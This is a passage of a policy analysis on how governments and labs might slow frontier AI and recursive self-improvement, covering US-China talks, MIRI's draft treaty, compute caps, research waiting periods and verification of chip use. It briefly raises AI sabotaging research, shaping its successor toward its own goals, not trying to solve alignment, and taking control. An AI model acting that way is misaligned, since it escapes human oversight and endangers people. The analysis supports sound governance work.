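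Under antitrust law, each lab can still slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow, and labs can lobby together for a law. They can also share security warnings or help write common tests at less legal risk, because courts weigh the benefits of that kind of cooperation against the harm. But a promise to stop training if a competitor stops looks much more like the agreements the law forbids. A court might treat a limit on training more leniently than a limit on sales, though few companies would want to be the first to test this in court.

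The government could permit an agreement among the labs in several ways. The Justice Department can state that it doesn't intend to challenge the agreement, but that wouldn't prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Presidents have mostly used the act to increase production, so using it to slow an industry down would invite a legal challenge. An exemption passed by Congress would be safer, but it would apply only to American law, and the labs also sell in Europe, which has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements.

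Permission would make an agreement legal, but it wouldn't require any lab to join. A lab that stayed out could overtake the others within months, and Zuckerberg has already argued against delaying American releases. So an American lab that stayed out would probably cause the companies' agreement to fail before Chinese labs had time to catch up. A law would also bind labs that didn't want to join. The main advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed, since four or five companies could settle terms while Congress was still holding hearings.

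If the labs fear China more than each other, they would agree only to a slowdown shorter than their lead over China. Their chief executives mention both pressures. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same month, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

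### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement with China would directly address the fear of being overtaken and remove the companies' best argument against domestic limits. But OpenAI would still worry about Anthropic, and Zhipu about Moonshot, until each government imposed the agreed limits on its own companies. The agreement would in practice require two national laws and a way for each country to check that the other was enforcing its law.

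A developer in a third country could undo a US–China agreement, but the developer would need a large number of advanced chips. Open-weight models would make this easier, because the developer could build on an existing one, and governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks self-interest should lead the American and Chinese governments to ban uncontrollable AI at home, even without an agreement. An American company that built such AI would take power away from the American government, and a Chinese company that did so would take it from the Communist Party. Once both governments had banned it, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else. Tegmark thinks they haven't acted because their leaders don't yet understand the danger, which he blames partly on a well-funded campaign to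 play it down.

The Center for American Progress makes a similar case about China, arguing that the Party has gone to great lengths to suppress political threats and that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. But the think tank suspects that Beijing trusts itself to control Chinese labs and worries more about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, a Chinese ban would not remove the danger that worries Beijing most, and Beijing would still need Washington to restrain American labs.

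A country that is behind might also gamble. If it expects to lose the race and thinks losing would be ruinous, it has less to lose from a disaster than the leader does, and rushing ahead recklessly may be its only chance of winning. The weaker country does this in some versions of Roussel and colleagues' model. Tegmark could reply that nobody wins by building an AI that obeys no one. That is a good answer to a government that is sure it would lose control, but it is much less persuasive to one that thinks it has an 85% chance of keeping it.

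So far, China, which is behind, has talked more about restraint than the United States has. The objection could still hold, because a country that is behind gains time to catch up when the leader slows down. Xi's calls for human control could come from real concern, a wish to slow the Americans, or both. A better test would be whether he accepted limits on Chinese labs that the United States could check.

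China also has opponents of restraint. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) named two of them, the science minister Yin Hejun and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI program. Brakel placed Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who leads the state's expert committee on AI governance, in a more cautious group. Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, thought the cautious group was winning for the time being.

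### A treaty with more countries

A treaty that included countries beyond the US and China would make it harder for a developer to escape the limits by moving abroad. It wouldn't slow the rivalry among American labs any more than a bilateral agreement would, because both would depend on American law. A country that refused to join could undo the treaty only if it had enough chips and expertise to train frontier models. Getting the few countries that could host a frontier lab to join would therefore matter much more than getting every member of the United Nations to join.

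Governments have many places to negotiate an agreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN gathered all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared to host its own AI conference in Shanghai. At that conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress calls Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative on AI supply chains.

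These are partly rival blocs, and the United States opposes any global rules. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A treaty covering many countries is therefore the least likely of these arrangements while he is president, unless it builds on an earlier agreement between him and Xi.

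### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI since at least November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel to discuss it. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered only one use of AI and did not limit its development.

Trump and Xi reached a trade deal when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earth exports and retaliation against American chip companies. AI safety became a separate subject in May 2026, when the two leaders met in Beijing and, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Geopolitechs, *China Announces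 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

Before the next round, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out conditions in a post that many observers took as a signal from the government. It called for distinguishing genuine security threats from mere technological competition. It also said the United States must first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies, singling out Anthropic. Washington had suggested asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

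In mid-September, after Amodei published his essay, Trump publicly responded to calls for a slowdown. He wrote in a series of posts that whoever won AI would win, and told reporters much the same in Ireland. Within two weeks, though, he and Xi had agreed in Washington to hold further talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents.

The American government's text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government's text announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far more capable than people. Apart from the name, the two texts are nearly identical. They commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, but not to take any step that would slow a lab.

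The channel is still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Part of the trouble is bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, none clearly in charge of testing models or negotiating with China, and describes a similar problem on the Chinese side.

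Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help the two countries agree on which models to restrict, although Bessent proposed no restrictions.

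### The meeting in Shenzhen

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed on anything new about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gave no terms. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

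China's official account mentions neither agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations generally.

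Bessent may have described a real understanding that China chose not to publish. But he described its scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military operations", which would allow very different weapons. Both versions would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but they would not affect how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

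The competition had sharpened that week. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. This partly reverses the administration's earlier loosening of those limits, though China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under license.

### The objection that China would win

In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, extends this into a case against any slowdown. Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race by owning the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hurt American chances of both. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded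 Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are adopting Chinese AI quickly, which gives Beijing influence over them.

Open-weight models raise a serious objection to rules on release. If every new model needs inspectors and an owner who can withdraw it, American companies can hardly release open weights, and Chinese models will fill the gap. But a government could limit the resources AI labs devote to automating their own research and still let them release weaker models openly. Download counts are also a poor measure of who is closest to recursive self-improvement.

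Leavy's argument about superintelligence holds for a long slowdown by the United States alone. But it doesn't apply to an agreement that slows both countries equally, because the gap between them would stay the same. Leavy's conclusion would still follow if China was certain to cheat or if nobody could catch it cheating, so the objection to a joint slowdown is about verification.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also publicly embraced AI as a means of global competition. This is another reason to doubt that they will act together.

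### Congress after the midterms

American politics became more favorable to domestic limits on AI in November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Lawmakers had already demanded that the administration publish its framework for releasing models, and the administration will find it harder to refuse a committee with subpoena power.

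Candidates in the election talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result was not a vote for a slowdown. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Members of Congress may now fear the industry's money less than they did when Leading the Future raised its first $100 million.

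Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. He can make many kinds of agreement with Xi without Congress, though a formal treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. But the new majority could make his diplomacy harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said that political changes in Washington, along with the new chip controls, could test the limits of the détente.

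Congress could limit American labs before or after an agreement with China, and either order has drawbacks. Acting first would use up some of the labs' lead and might give Beijing less reason to bargain. But it would also meet CCTV's demand that the United States apply the rules to its own companies, and negotiators could point to a working law. Waiting would preserve the lead, but the labs would keep accelerating while the two governments, which have not yet said who will answer their hotline, work out the terms.

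Congress could avoid some of this by writing a law with two stages. Modest limits would apply at once and expire after, say, 18 months. Stricter limits would take effect only if the president certified that China had adopted equivalent ones. American labs would know they wouldn't have to hold back indefinitely while Chinese labs caught up, and Beijing would know what it could get in return for restraint. Trump would have to sign the law and later certify China's limits. He is due to meet Xi again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

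## What an agreement would have to restrict

People disagree about where recursive self-improvement begins, so a law or US–China treaty could not simply forbid it and would have to limit something inspectors can recognize, such as the chips a lab holds or the models it uses for research. Pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, has become popular, but Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

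### Why self-improvement is hard to define

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and named agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. In the main one, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned most missiles of that range. Inspectors could weigh vehicles as they left former missile factories. Self-improvement would be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large objects with one purpose, because it is an activity and much of it looks like ordinary programming.

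*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI models make calculations on chips more efficient and write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Banning the whole range would outlaw routine software work, while a ban on only full RSI would take effect only after the danger had arrived. Many cases in between are ambiguous. For example, the Zhipu agent that tripled a system's throughput was helping the company serve customers, but researchers could use the same software to run experiments more cheaply.

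Self-improvement also happens inside labs before any release, so rules about releases come too late to stop it.

Restricting AI development gets harder every year as training methods improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years'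 worth of progress at once.

### What a rule could limit

Training compute is comparatively easy to measure because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A compute limit covers attempts to build much larger models but not improvements from better methods, which a lab could keep looking for with its existing models. It also blocks large models with harmless purposes unless the rule exempts them, and officials have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve.

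A limit on how many chips a lab holds would affect more of its work, because the lab needs chips both to train models and to run those models as AI researchers. But it would not rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software, which in the simple model needs no new chips if r is above 1. The limit would also hurt customers, because the lab uses the same chips to answer their requests.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead limit what labs use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Their proposal would move much of the research compute to customers and safety work, cutting this company's capabilities research to 19% and raising the share for customers to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping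 capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

Under such a cap, customers get more compute now but wait longer for better models. A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows. If the company in the example cut its research share from 64% to 15% and then doubled its total compute every year, it would return to its old amount of research compute in about two years.

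In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from capabilities research or from customers. In the main version of Gan's model, taking it from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. This seems to weaken the case for slowing research, but the model can't show whether long slowdowns would work better because it includes a deadline for every new capability.

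Restricting certain kinds of research would cover the better methods that compute limits don't. It would work badly against a few people exploring an unconventional approach on ordinary computers. It would also require governments to tell scientists what they may study and publish. Research meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable too.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests a way to avoid having to separate safety research from capabilities research. Labs would reserve perhaps 25% of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A lab that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then give its discoveries to its competitors. Publishing would also give those discoveries to any country outside the agreement.

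A limit on using new models in AI research comes closest to restricting self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues suggest that labs use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. A lab could still sell its newest model, so customers would lose little at first. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals. But people and older models could keep improving AI, and customers could use the new model for AI research unless the rule covered them too.

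In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more of its effect later.

A government could also limit how fast capabilities improve. Such a limit would cover progress from any source, including those nobody had thought to restrict. But the rate of improvement is hard to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. If a law had limited labs to twice the earlier pace, Anthropic could have been well within the limit or far over it. Officials would also learn about a violation only after the lab had built the model. Lifland and colleagues would use capability measurements to adjust the limits on compute, which doesn't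 require the measurements to be as precise.

They regard a limit on risk as the best rule in the long run, if governments could administer it well. For example, outside assessors might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Even at that limit, a company's risk would add up to about 11% over a year. The rule would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but assessors would have to estimate small probabilities of something that has never happened.

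Amodei favors letting the government block training or deployment when a model poses an unacceptable risk. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making a slowdown depend on whether a company can argue convincingly that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors under commercial pressure might approve the model anyway. A lab that waits until it is close to the danger may also be unable to stop in time.

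### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft agreement would limit training, chips and research together, because MIRI's researchers expect any one of these limits to fail without the others. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would initially be the only members of its executive council. The council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision.

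The rules on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

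The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so a lab could not legally repeat that training run. People could keep using existing models, but there is a separate limit on further training because many of these models are already public and someone could otherwise take one and improve it. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

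Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore train small models, but a prohibited training run would be impractically slow. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward and halt production wherever it could not track them. It could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

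The chip limit works only if training methods stop improving. If they kept improving threefold a year, after two years the same 16 chips could match that two-year run's result in less than three months. The draft therefore bans or controls research into training general-purpose AI more efficiently, spreading training across many small sites, designing better AI chips and building AI by methods other than machine learning. People could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

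The draft's main precedent for the research limits is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. It is still unclear whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. A ban on publishing AI research would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does and would probably be challenged in court.

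The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it, including many years of successful alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong protections against misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They leave the details to negotiators. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

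A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would stop a country from building up its chip industry while in the agreement and then withdrawing to race. Few governments would readily accept such a condition.

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who shares their view of the danger could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but they would be hard to justify to a government that thinks the risk from superintelligence is 1%.

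Progress in AI has also weakened the draft. As of August 2025, it considered existing models unlikely to do much to advance superintelligence, so it concentrated on preventing the training of new ones. It warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive and harder to check. Anthropic estimates that AI now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. An agreement signed today would have to restrict what existing models do as well as prevent the training of better ones.

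### Plan A and a global convention

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a broad set of policies, including an international effort to pace frontier AI development. In Plan A, governments coordinate internationally before they regulate much at home. By August the project's members had come to think it might be better to start with domestic rules. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American labs also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less to steal.

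Lifland and colleagues propose domestic rules that they think could work internationally with some changes. The first and simplest is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The government could then let research resume under limits that need more preparation, either a rule on the age of models used in research or a requirement to devote perhaps 70% of compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. That requirement would leave 5% for everything else, a third of what Larsen and Dean's cap would allow for capabilities research alone.

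Lifland now recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China were determined to race anyway, American labs would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. This first step depends less on trust, but it uses up some of the American lead.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention on the intelligence explosion. If such a convention took effect only once an explosion was under way, governments would need to agree on how to recognize one. That would be difficult because, as Ord warns, growth measured over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is happening. A safer trigger would be something a lab can record as it happens, such as the share of its research that AI leads, although Anthropic's figure for that share relies on ratings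 by its models.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's November outline for an American law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators in the labs, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and doesn't think obeying the law should protect companies from lawsuits.

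The speed limit is a waiting period during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same rule.

A developer could evade a rule on "significantly more capable" models by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes comparing each version with the last one to complete the required waiting period, so that small improvements add up. The wait would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. Until it ended, the developer could use the model only for safety testing, unless the auditor allowed another use to respond to an emergency.

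The lab could keep training the model during the wait. annawang argues that if the wait blocked training too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements would pile up until training resumed.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's proposal to start a 60-day wait only when a lab releases the model to the public. He reasons that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a lab that considers a model too dangerous to sell should not use it for self-improvement either. His rule would stop a lab from keeping its best model to itself and moving further ahead in secret. But it would also reward early release, possibly before the lab has finished making the model safe for the public.

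A waiting period gains less time if the lab can continue its research with the older model. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days, so that six generations take about two years, and the lab must wait 60 days before using a new model for research. If all capabilities research stops during the wait, the next generation arrives 60 days late. If the lab continues with the older model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the older model does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 40, so the next generation arrives only 20 days late.

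| Wait after each generation | Time for six generations if research stops | Extra time if research stops | Extra time if the older model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 804 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 1,080 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 1,260 days | 540 days | 180 days |

If older models can continue the research, two thirds of the gain disappears. Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's commitment restrict only the new model, so their effect would be closer to the last column.

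More detailed modeling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute these short delays to labs continuing to work with a model that is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. In both, the delay from even the longer wait is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

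Waiting periods would matter more if self-improvement became very fast. If a new model doubled the speed of research, half of each wait would become real delay, and if it made research ten times as fast, nine tenths would. Waits would also have more effect as generations got shorter. A 60-day wait that stopped all capabilities research would make a four-month generation 50% longer, but would triple the length of a one-month generation. With that wait, no lab could complete more than six generations a year, however good its AI became. This would prevent runaway growth of the kind that, as Ord showed, depends on the generation time shrinking toward zero.

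The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that after six more generations Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control. He calls even this assumption optimistic. The six waits would then gain humanity 84 days. He compares the policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

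Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a small first step and an experiment. The Straits Times reports that he may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a short wait is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lifland wants a much longer wait but considers the experiment useful practice.

Häggström is right that Anthropic's policy gains little time. Even his figure of 84 days is generous, because he assumes for the sake of argument that nobody makes progress during the waits. The policy could still show whether a large company can keep a new model out of its research, which lawmakers would want to know before imposing a longer wait on everyone.

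Competition makes it hard for Anthropic to adopt 60 days alone. In the example where older models continue, after about two years it would be 120 days behind where it would otherwise have been, which is longer than a three-month lead over an American competitor. A law that applied to every lab would avoid this disadvantage.

### A joint laboratory

In April 2025 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries build advanced AI together. They reject disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medical discoveries and enormous wealth, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something better. They note that sharing a model costs almost nothing because it is only software. If each country always had the other's best model, neither could gain a decisive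 advantage from better AI. But either country might promise to share its best model and secretly keep a better one.

Their solution is to make the joint lab the best in the world, so that each country can trust that it has the most advanced AI available. The plan has four main parts:

- A leading American lab and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property.
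- Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new lab, which would aim to have more compute than any other.
- The lab would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.
- The countries would divide the compute for running AI roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run enough copies of it.

The plan removes some of the reasons for racing but does not limit self-improvement. With the best researchers and the most chips, the joint lab might achieve it sooner. Goldstein and Salib expect the lab to be more careful because neither country would fear falling behind, but that would hold only if no outside lab were close. Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Zhipu would still be competing with it, so the joint lab could slow down safely only if the two governments restricted those companies too.

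A joint lab might work better after a halt than instead of one. MIRI's draft mentions a globally monitored project as a possible condition for resuming development, and by the time development resumed, governments would have built the means to restrict everyone else. Starting with a joint lab would give each country the other's best methods before either had reason to trust that the other had no secret program.

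### What the proposals share and where they conflict

Apart from the joint lab, the proposals suggest a common minimum. An agreement would have to:

- cover what labs do with unreleased models, as well as what they sell;
- limit AI research, or AI's part in it, because limits on training compute alone would miss better methods;
- bind every leading developer in the countries that join;
- let a technical body tighten the limits as methods improve, without renegotiating the whole agreement;
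- require reliable records of how labs use their compute.

Record-keeping is the easiest requirement to overlook. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period depends on records, because a lab could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

The proposals conflict most over how long to hold back. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and MIRI is prepared for decades. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI can help align its successors. If AI can do years of good safety research in months, a short delay may be enough. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI for this research might work for a very cautious developer, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be unable to solve alignment or might not be trying to, and a method that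 worked on weak AI would have to work the first time on AI capable of taking over.

They also differ on who should be ahead while the limits last. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead, and Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to have equal AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Negotiators could call it equal treatment to limit each country's capabilities research to 15% of its compute, or to limit both countries to the same number of chips. The first rule would leave American labs with about nine times as much compute for that research, while the second would remove their advantage.

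## How compliance could be checked and enforced

Each government would want proof that the other was keeping to whatever limits they chose. Inspectors would have to establish where the other country's chips are, what the chips are doing, what research people and AI agents are carrying out, and whether there are undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which analyzes more than 20 methods, warns that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. A perfect register of known chips would not reveal an unknown data center. Testing a rival's public products would reveal nothing about AI that a lab uses only for its own research, which is where self-improvement happens.

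Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, such as that developers can spread training across many small sites and that better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed. Several forecasts put automated AI research less than five years away, so an agreement signed now would have to start with cruder verification methods.

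### Finding the chips

Governments can look for data centers by satellite without asking permission. Large ones have their own substations and give off a lot of heat. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. The table combines that figure with estimates by Scher and colleagues of how easily governments could find sites of different sizes, and how soon each site could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

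| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | under 3 hours | hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | very difficult |

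A party trying to cheat would therefore build small sites, or put its chips somewhere that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminum smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that none has become a data center.

Chip registers could cover smaller sites. Under MIRI's draft, each country would list the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors saw them destroyed. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

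Governments could set up chip registers within months, but older chips would be harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips. China also has its own chip factories, which foreign inspectors would need to enter. New software could make chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install it and a government could probably defeat it. A register would also give each country a list of the other's most valuable targets.

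### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can watch the chips with cameras and measure the data center's power use, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires much faster connections than running one, so slow connections would make it hard to train a new model while still letting companies serve customers with existing ones.

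Governments could start using these methods quickly, though foreign inspectors would learn a good deal about a site's layout and capacity. MIRI's draft allows lighter, more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers, which makes those sites obvious places to hide a forbidden project.

Slow cables would do much less to prevent recursive self-improvement, because a finished model can write code and plan experiments. Scher and colleagues warn that this use is much harder to check than training, yet much verification work focuses on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for better rules, because the science of AI safety isn't developed enough to support better ones.

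To check more detailed rules without seeing a lab's secrets, countries could use records that prove what a computer did. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Equipment in the data center converts the data passing through it into short codes called cryptographic commitments, which the other country keeps. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a code, but changing the data would produce a different code.
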